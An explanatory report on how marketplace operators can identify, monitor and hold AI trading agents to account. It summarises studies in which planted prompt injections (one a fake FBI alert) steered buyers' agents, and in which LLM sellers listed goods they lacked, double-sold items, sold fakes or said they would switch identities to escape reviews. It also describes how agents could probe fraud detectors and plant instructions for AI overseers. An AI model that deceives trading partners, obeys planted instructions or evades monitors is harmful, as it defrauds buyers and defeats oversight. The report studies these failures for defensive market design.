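*AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks that anyone can join. Honest agents limit how much they will risk on each part of the network, so a cheat can't raise the total at risk in its own part by creating more fake accounts there. This caps the damage without identifying anyone, but it leaves victims with no one to hold responsible.

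### How marketplaces check human sellers

Two laws now require large marketplaces to identify their sellers. One of them, the EU's Digital Services Act, makes a marketplace collect a trader's contact details, proof of identity and payment account before the trader can sell to consumers in the EU (Article 30). The marketplace must make its best efforts to check these details, show some of them to buyers and suspend traders who don't correct errors. Small marketplaces are exempt.

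The American INFORM Consumers Act covers sellers only once they have made at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue on one marketplace within a year, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The marketplace then has 10 days to collect the seller's bank, tax and contact details and another 10 to verify them. If a seller doesn't supply the details, the marketplace must warn it and suspend it after 10 more days. Marketplaces face penalties of $50,120 per violation. The FTC settled its first case under the Act with the shopping site Temu, according to *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms, FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

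The INFORM Act suits sellers whose sales grow at human speed. An agent could make 200 sales in minutes and leave before the first 10 days were up. A principal with many agents could spread its sales over many accounts to keep each below $5,000. The Act also covers only new or unused physical consumer goods, which excludes Celine's bike and the data and software services that agents buy from one another.

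Large operators go further than the American law requires. Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026) describes checks on government identity documents, bank statements and addresses for every new seller, and further checks if an account's activity later looks unusual. Cheats respond by paying real people to register accounts and then selling those accounts. In 2025, Chinese police working with Amazon detained 151 brokers who had recruited people to open such accounts or deceived them into doing so.

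### What the figures on blocked accounts can't show

Amazon blocked 6 million attempts to open seller accounts in 2020, 2.5 million in 2021 and over 800,000 in 2022, according to its *2022 Brand Protection Report*. It blocked over 700,000 in 2023, according to that year's *Brand Protection Report*. TikTok Shop declined 1.6 million applications in the second half of 2024, according to MediaPost, and 1.4 million in the first half of 2025, according to Social Media Today.

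Amazon interprets its falling numbers as a sign that its checks deter cheats. That may be right, but the figures include only failed attempts, so cheats who successfully switched from forged documents to borrowed identities would also disappear from the count. The figures also count applications rather than people, so one persistent cheat could account for thousands. TikTok's figure covers everyone who fell short of its standards, which could include honest sellers with a missing document.

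TikTok Shop also removed over 700,000 sellers in the first half of 2025, mostly for breaking its rules. Many of these sellers had passed the entry check, although a seller can break the rules under its real name.

An operator could estimate how many false accounts get through by choosing admitted sellers at random and investigating each one thoroughly. It would also help to know the black-market price of a borrowed identity, because a cheat can get past identity checks and return by paying it. That price is the cost of a new identity in the bicycle example. If it is $20, strict document checks deter the cheat less than a $25 fee would.

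### Credentials that lead back to a company

An agent has no passport, so proposals for agents aim to connect each one to a person or organisation that an operator can verify. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees LEIs, which are codes that identify companies and other organisations in financial transactions. It also has a digitally signed version, the vLEI, that software can check. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes to extend this with a credential that shows whom an agent acts for and what it may do. Admission could work like this:

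1. An approved issuer checks that a company exists and gives it a vLEI.
2. The company signs a credential for its agent, which states the agent's powers and when they expire.
3. The agent shows the operator this credential and signs a fresh random message, which proves that it holds the matching secret key.
4. The operator follows the signatures back to the company and checks that nobody has revoked them.

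GLEIF expects agents to work in groups, often for short periods, so their owners may need to issue and revoke credentials "on the fly". It warns that this could be difficult if every step needs approval from an outside body. In the procedure above, only the first step needs such approval, so the company could create 1,000 agents in a minute. Their credentials would all lead back to the company, so the operator could still suspend them all at once, and copying an agent would no longer help it escape a ban.

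This is still a proposal, and it comes from the organisation whose identifiers it would use. It also suits companies better than individuals. Rowan has no LEI, so someone else would have to vouch for his agent. A card network could do it through his bank, which already knows who he is. According to GLEIF, Visa and Mastercard have been processing payments by agents under their own schemes since December 2025.

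Verifying a company may not be enough to ensure that someone can be held responsible. A cheat can set up a shell company with no assets, and a fine does little to deter a company that can't pay it. The operator also needs to know who controls the company, or the same person could return with another one.

### Registries that anyone can join

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, is more open. Anyone can register an agent and receive a numbered token, which can link to a file describing the agent and its services. A second registry records feedback. The standard has been in use since January 2026.

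*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service, or roughly 12,000 agents (7% of the total). More than half of the Ethereum entries had no link to a file. Nearly half of them came from 446 bulk transactions, one of which created 182 agents.

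An empty entry may have an innocent explanation, since some platforms register identities in bulk for their users. An account linked to one platform, Nookplot, passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens to separate addresses.

Registrations have since grown quickly, reaching 530,266 across 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026, according to *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey since updated with newer data. On BNB Chain, most addresses registered a single agent, which fits people opening many wallets to collect free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each. Limiting registrations per address wouldn't stop people who open many wallets, and checking that each address belongs to a real person wouldn't stop someone from registering many agents at one address. *Web3 x AI Agents* argues that registration fees wouldn't stop the latter either, but a fee on every entry should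 make bulk registration more expensive.

One company can run 33 agents as long as it answers for all of them. The danger is that one owner can pose as 33 unrelated owners. For example, ERC-8004 bars owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can review them from a new wallet, and each review costs about a quarter of a cent on Base.

Xiong and colleagues looked for such reviewers by tracing who first funded each reviewer's wallet. They found that 90.6% of reviewers on Base shared an original funder with other reviewers, as did 73.5% on Ethereum and 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain. Two strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange could share a funder, so the method may flag some honest reviewers. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks much more like automation. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of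 each principal rather than each address.

Registries also don't solve the problem of moving between marketplaces. Agentverse, a platform for hosting agents, had more than 36,000 registered by March 2026. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) treats whether an agent created there could prove its identity and reputation on another company's platform as an open problem. Until it can, honest agents have to rebuild their reputations in each new market, and banned agents can start again somewhere else with a clean record.

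### Which model is running, and whether it has changed

A credential can show who is responsible for an agent, but it doesn't show which model writes the agent's messages. A signature proves only that the sender has the right key, and any program can use a key. Gong argues that an agent's identity should also include its model or software version. If a cheat finds a message that tricks one model into overpaying, the operator could use this information to pause every agent that runs on that model.

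One way to check is to run the agent on a chip with a protected area, which signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. ERC-8004 has a third registry for this kind of evidence, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it by mid-May 2026. Many agents send their questions to a model on another company's servers. In that case the fingerprint covers only the program that sends the questions, and the model company would have to sign the answers too.

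Even a perfect check at admission can soon go out of date. A model company can update a model without changing its name. A principal using the same model can tell its agent to describe bikes accurately one day and hide their faults the next. The operator could demand a new fingerprint each time the agent connects and lower the agent's trading limits after a major change. But it couldn't sensibly do so for every new instruction, because honest principals change their instructions with every purchase.

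For sanctions, the principal matters most. If Celine switches models or rewrites her agent's instructions, she still owes Rowan a bicycle. The operator should worry more when an account gets a new owner. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the feedback transfers with it. A cheat could buy a good record, much as cheats buy seller accounts on Amazon. An operator can prevent this by treating a new owner as a new applicant.

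### Holding traders responsible without publishing their names

Identity checks reduce privacy. A company may not want its suppliers to learn what else its agents are buying, and Rowan may not want every seller to know his name and address. But Ford and Strauss, in a paper on online pseudonyms, argue that accountability usually fails because people can discard their identities, not because the identities are anonymous. A trader could therefore keep its name private and still be unable to replace a pseudonym that the operator has banned.

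Friedman and Resnick propose doing this with "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers". In their analogy, Rowan writes a pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. An intermediary checks his signature and confirms that he has never asked for a pseudonym in this market before. It then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. Rowan now has a certified pseudonym that the intermediary doesn't know. Encryption can do the same with digital messages.

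The intermediary could still guess that a new pseudonym is Rowan's if it appears just after his request, so Rowan should wait a random time before using it. Borrowed identities also remain a problem, because someone could sell their only pseudonym to a cheat. A buyer can't sue a pseudonym. That may be acceptable for a ten-cent purchase, but for a $65,000 one, the operator should know the seller's real name and be able to reveal it in a dispute.

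Selective disclosure is a compromise in which an agent proves some facts about its principal and hides the rest. The issuer of a credential scrambles each fact separately, along with a random number that prevents guessing, and signs the whole list. Rowan's agent can then reveal only that he is a verified buyer with authority to spend up to $100. The seller scrambles those facts in the same way and checks that they match the signed list, but can't read his name or address. If the agent shows the same list every time, sellers can compare records and link his purchases. The issuer can prevent this by giving him many single-use credentials.

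The INFORM Act similarly distinguishes between what marketplaces must collect and what they must show buyers. They must collect bank and tax details from every seller above the threshold but don't have to show them to buyers. They must disclose a seller's name and address only once the seller's annual revenue reaches $20,000, and sellers who work entirely from home can keep their street address private. Marketplaces must also protect the data, and they can't use details collected solely to comply with the Act for any other purpose unless the law requires it.

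## Monitoring: what an operator can and cannot see

Knowing who is responsible for an agent helps only if the operator notices when the agent breaks a rule. Trade takes place on the operator's own computers, so it can keep a copy of every message, offer and payment. But it can't see whether the brakes on a bike for sale work, what a principal has told an agent to do, or what two agents email each other. Fast agents also produce far more records than people could read.

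### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Threats, requests to pay elsewhere, instructions planted for another agent's model | Whether a plausible claim is true |
| Commitments | One bike promised to two buyers, an order above the buyer's limit | A single promise from a seller who has no bike |
| Payments | Non-payment, money that circles back to the payer | Whether the seller earned the money |
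| Delivery | Missing or late parcels, sales confirmed before the goods arrive | An empty box, or a bike with bad brakes |
| Buyer reports | Goods that differ from their description | Losses that buyers don't notice, and false complaints |

Frauds by people show why an operator needs several kinds of information. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of an eBay seller who mailed empty packages. Delivery records would show only that each parcel arrived, so the buyers had to reveal the fraud. The paper also cites a police warning about Facebook Marketplace, where sellers handed over goods after seeing fake payment confirmations. A marketplace that handled the payments itself would have known that no money had arrived.

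Messages are the most plentiful evidence and the least reliable. Comparing a plausible claim with another record helps more than reading it closely. If a seller claims 200 five-star reviews, for example, the operator can check the seller's profile. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that an agent may claim to have finished a job when it hasn't. It also points out that agents from different companies may use a word such as "deadline" differently, so what looks like a broken promise may be a misunderstanding.

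When a deal goes wrong, neither company can easily reconstruct it, because each company's logs cover only its own systems. An operator can record both sides, provided that the agents use only channels it monitors, a restriction that Reid and colleagues list among their controls. The operator also has to keep checking what agents post. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents. The site also let people edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could become harmful after someone had vetted it. A marketplace should therefore check a listing again whenever its text changes.

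### Violations that leave the same record

Early research on norms for software agents mostly assumed that a monitor could see everything relevant. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) dropped that assumption. A monitor can't apply a rule if it can't establish the facts the rule depends on, however well it reasons.

The paper illustrates this with a road that has a speed limit of 60 mph. Cars travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph, but the camera can tell only whether a car is going faster than 70. It can therefore detect that a car at 80 is speeding, but it cannot distinguish a car at 70, which is also speeding, from a car at 60.

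More generally, a monitor can ask a fixed set of yes-or-no questions at each moment. Two histories look identical to it if they produce the same answers at every step. It can then reach one of three verdicts:

- The trader broke the rule, if every history that fits the answers contains a violation.
- The trader obeyed the rule, if none of them does.
- The monitor can't tell, if some do and some don't.

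Suppose Celine's agent says her bike's brakes work. The messages, offer, payment and delivery record will be the same whether or not they do. Until Rowan, the buyer, tries the brakes, the operator can't tell whether the agent lied, and neither could a more capable language model reading the same records. Limited observation is the central difficulty in this research because an operator can't punish a violation it can't distinguish from compliance.

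The obvious remedy is to observe more. Bulling and colleagues studied how to combine several limited monitors into one that can check a given rule. A marketplace could combine its own records with the carrier's parcel weights. This would reveal an empty box, but not a product with bad brakes.

Alternatively, the operator can weaken the rule until the monitor can check it. On the road, that means punishing only speeds above 70. Alechina and colleagues give a method for finding the weaker rule that misses as few violations as possible without ever punishing anyone who obeyed the original. The method can take exponentially longer as the rules grow more complex, but simple cases are easy. An operator can't check whether every description is true, but it can stop traders from listing a bike as "like new" if they bought it there last week as "damaged". Traders need to know which rule the operator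 enforces. Publishing it also shows cheats what they can get away with, though fast agents would find that out anyway by trying.

*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) proposes inferring unobserved actions from observed ones. For example, if Rowan resells the bike, he must have received it, even if nobody recorded the delivery. The inference is safe only when no other course of events fits the records.

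Traders could also help with monitoring. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that rewards agents for monitoring one another, using the fees they pay for its services. Agents could check one another's listings with very little effort. But sellers have a motive to accuse their rivals, and a principal with many agents could have them ignore one another's violations.

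### False listings and fast offers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well buyers' agents cope when nobody filters what sellers write. In this Microsoft simulation, agents for up to 100 customers searched among 300 businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid. The businesses were fictional restaurants and building contractors, and each customer wanted particular items and features at the lowest price.

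The researchers gave some businesses dishonest descriptions containing fake awards, invented reviews, warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or instructions aimed at the customer's language model. One set of instructions told agents to always choose the business. A stronger set was written as an emergency alert saying that the FBI was investigating the competition.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the fake emergency had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and planted instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

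An operator could catch many of these tactics by reading the listings. An emergency alert doesn't belong in a restaurant's description, and the operator can check a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers against its own sales records. An invented quotation from a happy diner would be harder to detect.

The experiment's other main finding was that buyers' agents favored the first offer they received, which is not a violation. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was smaller in some cases. When GPT-4.1 chose contractors, the first offer won 60% of the time and the third won 13%. Sellers would therefore gain more from replying faster than from offering better prices.

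No single deal would reveal this problem, since every message is valid and the buyer gets what it agreed to. The operator would have to compare the order of offers with outcomes across many deals. It could then hold all offers until a set time and deliver them together. That might work, because the stronger models showed little preference for businesses listed first in search results.

These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. BazaarBench is newer and larger, but it measures different failures, so it doesn't show whether these results hold for current models.

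### A market with a hidden record of the truth

BazaarBench is especially useful for judging what an operator would miss. Its simulator records who owns each item and what condition it was in when it entered the market, so the researchers can compare agents' claims with the truth.

Wang and colleagues ran three markets for second-hand goods, each with 100 agents trading for 30 simulated days. All the agents in a market used the same model, which was GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini. Each agent began with three to eight items from a sample of eBay listings, a type of product to look for, and limits on the prices it could pay or accept. The researchers told each agent to list only items it owned, describe them truthfully and keep personal information private.

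The agents still failed in several ways. This table counts failures that ran their full course, such as a completed sale of an item the seller didn't have:

| Failure | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstating an item's condition | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Listing an item the seller doesn't have | 28 | 17 | 37 |
| Promising one item to several buyers | 141 | 144 | 65 |
| Confirming a sale before inspection or delivery | 88 | 321 | 49 |
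| Exposing personal details or arranging payment elsewhere | 49 | 8 | 76 |
| Persuading another agent with an unsupported claim about reputation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 306 | 490 | 229 |

Some of these failures cost no one money. For instance, sending a photo that shows a house number without choosing the privacy option counts as exposing personal details. Agents also made 282 unsupported claims about reputation that reached other traders, but no recipient acted on them.

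The researchers call these 30-day runs L0. They then copied the final state of each market and ran it for another seven days, with a chosen model controlling the same 20 agents. They tested the three models above along with GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B, each under three sets of instructions:

- L1 kept the ordinary instructions.
- L2 added pressure, including targets of three sales within five days and two purchases within three days.
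- L3 told the 20 agents to get money out of other traders, for example by listing items they didn't own.

Under L1, all five models sometimes tried to promise one item to several buyers, with 71 attempts in total. Under L2 there were 107, although nobody had told the agents to break a rule. Busier trading accounts for some of this 51% increase, but the number of deals these agents made as sellers rose by only 18%.

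The share of sellers' deals that went through with an unavailable or misdescribed item rose from 15% under L1 to 33% under L3, but the increase varied widely by model. The share rose from 14% to 55% for GPT-5.4 and from 13% to 16% for GPT-5.5. A principal who wanted to cheat could choose the more obedient model.

An operator that relied on the marketplace's own records would have missed most of the change. The marketplace counted a deal as complete when both agents confirmed it, and by that measure the completion rate fell 3 points, from 86% under L1 to 83% under L3. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the rates, assuming that any buyer who inspected an unavailable or misdescribed item would discover the problem and refuse it. The recalculated rate fell 14 points, from 70% to 56%.

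Part of this gap arose because, when a buyer inspected an item, the simulator returned the quality score stored with the listing without checking what the seller really had. In 1,407 of the 1,422 deals that the recalculation rejected, the score matched the seller's description. The simulator had also generated 2,319 warnings of possible mismatches but never showed them to buyers. So the results don't show that buyers' agents ignore good evidence. In 38 deals under L3, inspection did return a score below the advertised condition, and the buyers cancelled 31 of them.

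Accurate inspection could remove most of the reward for cheating. The tested agents earned an average of $20 a week under L1 and $33 under L3, but these averages would fall to $17.65 and $18.18 if buyers detected and refused the bad items they inspected.

Accepting several offers for the same item is the most persistent failure by sellers under ordinary instructions, and one of the easiest to prevent. BazaarBench deliberately allowed it, but a real marketplace could reserve the item as soon as the seller accepted an offer, using only its record of commitments. A seller could still list the same bike twice, or list a bike that doesn't exist, and the operator would need evidence from outside its own records to detect either.

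Wang and colleagues caution that their figures are not estimates of fraud on live marketplaces. The figures come from three simulated markets, and the highest rates come from agents that the researchers had told to cheat.

### Detected fraud and actual fraud

Real operators have no complete record of which sales are fraudulent, so their published figures count only the fraud they found. That number depends on both the amount of fraud and the share they catch. An operator that removes 4,750 fraudulent sales might have caught 95% of 5,000 or 10% of 47,500.

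Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. A rise in removals could mean more fraud or better detection, and Amazon's falling count of blocked account applications is ambiguous in the same way.

An operator can estimate the actual fraud rate by investigating a random sample of trades. If it investigates 10,000 trades and finds 50 frauds, the true rate is probably between 0.4% and 0.7%. The same sample gives a less precise estimate of the share of fraud the detector catches, because that estimate rests on only 50 cases. A detector that catches 95% of fraud should miss two or three of them, but an operator that finds two or three misses can't rule out a true catch rate of 90% or 98%.

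### False alarms at a million trades a day

A detector can be accurate on almost every trade and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a marketplace handles a million trades a day and 0.5% of them are fraudulent. Its detector catches 95% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest trades. Each day:

- It catches 4,750 of the 5,000 frauds and misses 250.
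- It also flags 9,950 of the 995,000 honest trades.
- That makes 14,700 flags, of which about 32% are correct.

If a person spends five minutes on each flag, the reviews take 1,225 hours a day, or full-time work for about 153 people. The reason for so many false alarms is that honest trades outnumber frauds by 199 to 1. In general:

share of flags that are correct = (fraud rate × share of frauds caught) ÷ share of all trades flagged

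Reducing false alarms helps much more here than catching the last few frauds. If fraud became rarer while the detector stayed the same, on the other hand, most of the reviewers' work would be wasted:

| Fraud rate | Honest trades wrongly flagged | Flags a day | Correct flags | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 14,700 | 32% | 1,225 |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 5,745 | 83% | 479 |
| 0.05% | 1% | 10,470 | 5% | 873 |

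The errors also fall unevenly on traders. An honest seller who makes 100 sales a day can expect one false flag every day, so an operator that suspended sellers after a single flag would soon lose its busiest ones. The operator should instead look at the share of each seller's trades that it flags. Five flags in 100 sales would be very unusual for an honest seller if the errors were random. But the errors may not be random, because a seller of unusual goods could trigger the same false alarm with every sale.

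Agents can also lower the detector's success rate by testing it. Suppose each new wording of a fraudulent listing has an independent 5% chance of getting through. A cheat who tries 14 wordings has a better than even chance of getting at least one through, and an agent can write 14 in seconds. The operator can respond by counting rejected attempts, provided it counts them per principal rather than per agent.

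### Automated overseers

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, argue that people will often be unable to oversee agents in real time and that AI overseers will be critical. They compare agent markets to high-frequency share trading, in which automated traders probably caused the "flash crash" of 2010. But they don't think AI overseers can be effective on their own, and they call for laws and institutions to support them.

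An operator could divide monitoring into three tiers. Automated overseers would screen every trade. For each flagged trade, an automated adjudicator would gather the contract, messages and delivery records, then clear the trade or uphold the flag. People would review the upheld flags.

Suppose the adjudicator in the example above also recognises 95% of frauds and upholds 1% of flags on honest trades, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the overseers'. It would pass on about 4,610 flags, 98% of them correct. Human review would fall from 1,225 hours a day to 384. But the adjudicator would also clear about 240 real frauds, so the number that escape would nearly double, from 250 to about 490.

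The most important assumption is that the two tiers make unrelated mistakes. If both use the same model and read the same messages, whatever misleads one will often mislead the other. If the adjudicator cleared only half of the false flags, people would receive about 9,490 cases, fewer than half of them correctly flagged, and would need 791 hours to review them.

Using a different model for the adjudicator would help somewhat, but giving it different evidence would help more. An adjudicator that asks the carrier for a parcel's weight can catch an empty box that it would miss by rereading the messages. Human reviewers have the same problem, since a person who spends five minutes on the messages about Celine's bike still can't tell whether the brakes work.

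Overseers that read free text are also open to attack. A cheat can plant instructions for them in a listing, as dishonest businesses did for buyers' agents in Magentic Marketplace. The operator can limit the damage by using ordinary software to check commitments and payments, since planted instructions have no effect on a program that only compares numbers.

Automated reading also costs money. BazaarBench used GPT-5 to judge the failures that depended on the text of messages and reasoning, and human reviewers agreed with 188 of the 200 judgments they sampled. The judging cost an estimated $6,487 for 357,608 agent decisions, or about 1.8 cents per decision. A purchase usually takes several decisions, so judging all of them this way could cost more than the purchase itself when an agent is paying less than ten cents, as most x402 buyers do. Small trades would need cheaper checks, with a language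 model reading only a sample.

None of the three tiers re-examines trades that the overseers pass. The overseers miss 250 frauds a day among 985,300 unflagged trades, or about one in 3,900. Finding one by random checks would take about 330 hours at five minutes per trade, even if every check were conclusive. Buyers already have the goods, so using their reports takes much less work, though it finds only the frauds they can recognise.

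## Escrow and bonds: holding money until delivery is checked

A buyer's complaint is much more effective if the operator already holds money from the trade. This can be the buyer's payment, held in escrow, or a bond posted by the seller. Both depend on finding out what the seller delivered, which is easy for some goods and very hard for others.

### A sale through escrow

Suppose the agents for Rowan and Celine have signed a form for her $65 bicycle, with delivery due by Friday and a day for inspection. The sale then works like this:

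1. Rowan's agent pays $65 to the operator, which tells Celine's agent that the money has arrived.
2. Celine delivers the bike, and her agent reports the delivery.
3. The operator compares the report with any other evidence, such as a carrier's scan, and starts the inspection period.
4. If Rowan accepts the bike or the day passes without a complaint, the operator releases the $65 to Celine.
5. If the bike doesn't arrive by Friday, the operator refunds Rowan.
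6. If Rowan challenges the delivery, the operator freezes the money until someone decides who should get it.

The operator's message in step 1 is important because buyers can lie about having paid. Degu's *Truuze* describes a marketplace of that name where AI agents sell services to people and every payment goes through escrow. According to the technology site ClawdBytes, buyers discovered that an agent might hand over a file if they told it they had already paid. Truuze's agents now ignore what customers say about payment and wait for the platform's message that the money has arrived.

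The rules also have to specify who gets the money if nobody does anything. Without a deadline, Rowan could keep the bike and leave Celine unpaid by staying silent. Truuze pays the seller 48 hours after delivery, so a customer who doesn't look at the app for two days loses the chance to object. Abbababa, a service that lets agents buy tasks from one another, allows only 24 hours. Short deadlines are less of a problem when the buyer's agent can check the goods itself, which takes seconds. But an agent can't test a bike's brakes, so Rowan still needs a day to do that himself.

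### What a bond adds

Escrow removes the reward for not delivering, but it does little to stop false descriptions. Suppose Celine could get $45 for the bike if she admitted that the brakes were worn and $65 if she claimed they worked. Rowan has an even chance of noticing during the inspection. If he does, he returns the bike for a refund, and Celine sells it honestly to someone else for $45. Lying therefore brings her $55 on average, $10 more than honesty. She would still gain by lying if Rowan noticed nine times out of ten, because getting caught still leaves her with the $45 sale. The wasted time might deter a person, but it hardly matters to an agent.

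A bond makes the attempt expensive. If Celine must deposit her own money to back the claim about the brakes, she loses it when Rowan notices. Honesty is then the better choice when:

bond > extra gain from the lie × (chance it succeeds ÷ chance of losing the bond)

If half of buyers would notice, a bond of just over $20 is enough. If only one in ten would, the bond has to exceed $180, nearly three times the price of the bike.

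An honest seller gets the bond back, so posting one costs her much less than it costs a liar. Buyers can therefore treat the bond as evidence that the seller's claim is true, even if she is new. Honest newcomers can post a bond instead of going through the long probation that is otherwise necessary when new pseudonyms are easy to create.

### TruthMarketTwin

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested bonds in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market where ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds. Every buyer and seller ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. The researchers ran each version of the market five times.

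In each round, a seller had $18 to spend on making goods, and the platform fixed the prices:

| Quality | Cost to make | Price | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $4 | $8 | $12 |
| Low | $2 | $3 | $4 |

Sellers could advertise low-quality goods as high-quality. Buyers saw each seller's ratings but learned the true quality only after buying. In one version of the market, ratings were the only safeguard. In the other, a seller could also attach an $8 bond to a claim of high quality. A buyer who received a fake could then pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8, because a challenge always revealed the good's true quality.

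An honest high-quality sale earns the seller $4. A fake earns the seller $6 if nobody challenges it, but the seller loses $2 if the bond is forfeited. If p is the chance of a successful challenge, a bonded fake earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than $4 once p exceeds one quarter. The paper's appendix gives the same threshold. Buyers have good reason to challenge, since a successful challenge turns a $4 loss into a $3 gain.

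However, that threshold comes from comparing one honest item with one fake, and a fake costs half as much to make. A seller on a fixed budget can use $4 to make one honest item, which earns $4, or two fakes, which together earn 12 − 16p dollars. The honest item earns more only if more than half of the fakes lose their bonds.

In the market with only ratings, the researchers asked every seller hypothetical questions in every round. All of them said they would sell low quality if this were the last round, and in 63% of answers, sellers said they would take a new identity to escape bad reviews. Each question had two possible answers, and the sellers had been instructed to pursue only profit. The question about new identities also included a statement that the seller had many bad reviews for fraud, whether or not it did. In practice, sellers changed identity about 11 times per run, out of at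 most 100 opportunities.

Adding bonds was followed by a large improvement:

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Fakes sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Fakes fell from 13% of sales to 3%, but most of the buyers' extra gain came from the increase in honest high-quality sales, from 216 to 365 per run.

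The bonds don't seem to have worked by taking money from cheats. The sellers' reported profits equal $4 for every honest high-quality sale, $1 for every honest low-quality sale and $6 for every fake, with nothing deducted for lost bonds. The buyers' total also includes no winnings from challenges. Either nobody won a challenge or the totals leave challenges out.

Quite possibly, nobody won a bond. Bonds were optional, and buyers bought every item on offer, including those claimed to be high quality without a bond. A seller could therefore make a false claim without posting a bond and keep the $6. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a seller interested only in profit would do this. GPT-4o mostly didn't, perhaps because the rules about bonds drew its attention to honest claims, but a newer model might find the loophole. An operator could close it by requiring a bond for every claim of high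 quality, or buyers' agents could refuse to pay the high price without one.

The experiment didn't give ratings a fair test either. Since everything sold at a fixed price, a bad rating cost the seller nothing.

Lei and colleagues also tried three kinds of financial pressure, which they introduced by posting bad news in a channel where the sellers could talk to one another:

| News | Fakes sold, ratings only | Fakes sold, ratings and bonds |
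|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| A loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Bonds made no detectable difference to the number of fakes in the price war, since that number varied by about seven between runs. The platform hadn't changed its prices, so an honest high-quality sale still earned $4, and the agents were reacting only to what they had read. This contradicts Lei and colleagues' suggestion that the price war reduced the profit from honest sales.

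Surprisingly, sellers restrained only by ratings sold fewer fakes after bad financial news (7 to 10 per run) than without it (46). In the runs with the hypothetical questions, they listed 132. Because changes to the messages and setup can alter cheating this much, five runs with one model are weak evidence of how much bonds reduce it.

### When the check makes mistakes

Real operators will sometimes misjudge a challenge. In TruthMarketTwin, an error could cost an honest seller the $8 bond. If a seller loses the bond with probability d on a fake and e on an honest sale, the expected profit is 6 − 8d dollars on the fake and 4 − 8e dollars on the honest sale. Honesty is therefore more profitable only when d exceeds e by more than 0.25.

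Errors also give buyers a reason to lie. A false challenge costs $1 and wins $8 if the operator upholds it, so lying is profitable when the operator upholds more than one in eight false challenges. An agent can discover this by trial and error and then challenge everything it buys. If every sale were challenged and the operator wrongly upheld one in five challenges, honest sellers would lose an average of $1.60 per sale.

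The operator could raise the challenge fee to $3, which would make false challenges unprofitable unless the operator upheld more than three in eight of them. A cheated buyer would still come out $5 ahead by challenging. But buyers who weren't sure they could prove their case would be more likely not to challenge, and more fakes would go unpunished. Refunding the fee to buyers who win would reduce this problem.

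### Bonds and refunds with human buyers

In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) tested bonds over about 5,000 rounds of sales, with language models as the sellers and 250 people as the buyers. According to Lei and colleagues' summary, the sellers advertised deceptively when ratings were the only safeguard, and bonds reduced the deception and raised honest sellers' profits. Bonds had an effect in the same direction in Lei and colleagues' own simulation.

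A related working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes the buyers in more detail. It also had 250 buyers, but its seven sellers followed fixed scripts, such as always cheating or switching to low quality after each sale. Half of the buyers used a market with bonds, where products with a bond cost 20% more.

In that market, products with a bond made their first sale 3.3 rounds sooner than products without one, a big advantage in a seven-round game. But about 1.5 rounds of that gap arose because products without a bond took longer to sell than they did in the other market, so bonds helped some sellers partly at the expense of the rest.

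Buyers were worse off in the market with bonds, and total sales were 11.4% lower. The researchers had raised the price of bonded products without giving buyers more money, so sales were almost certain to fall. In a competitive market, the premium for a bonded product should be closer to what the bond costs an honest seller.

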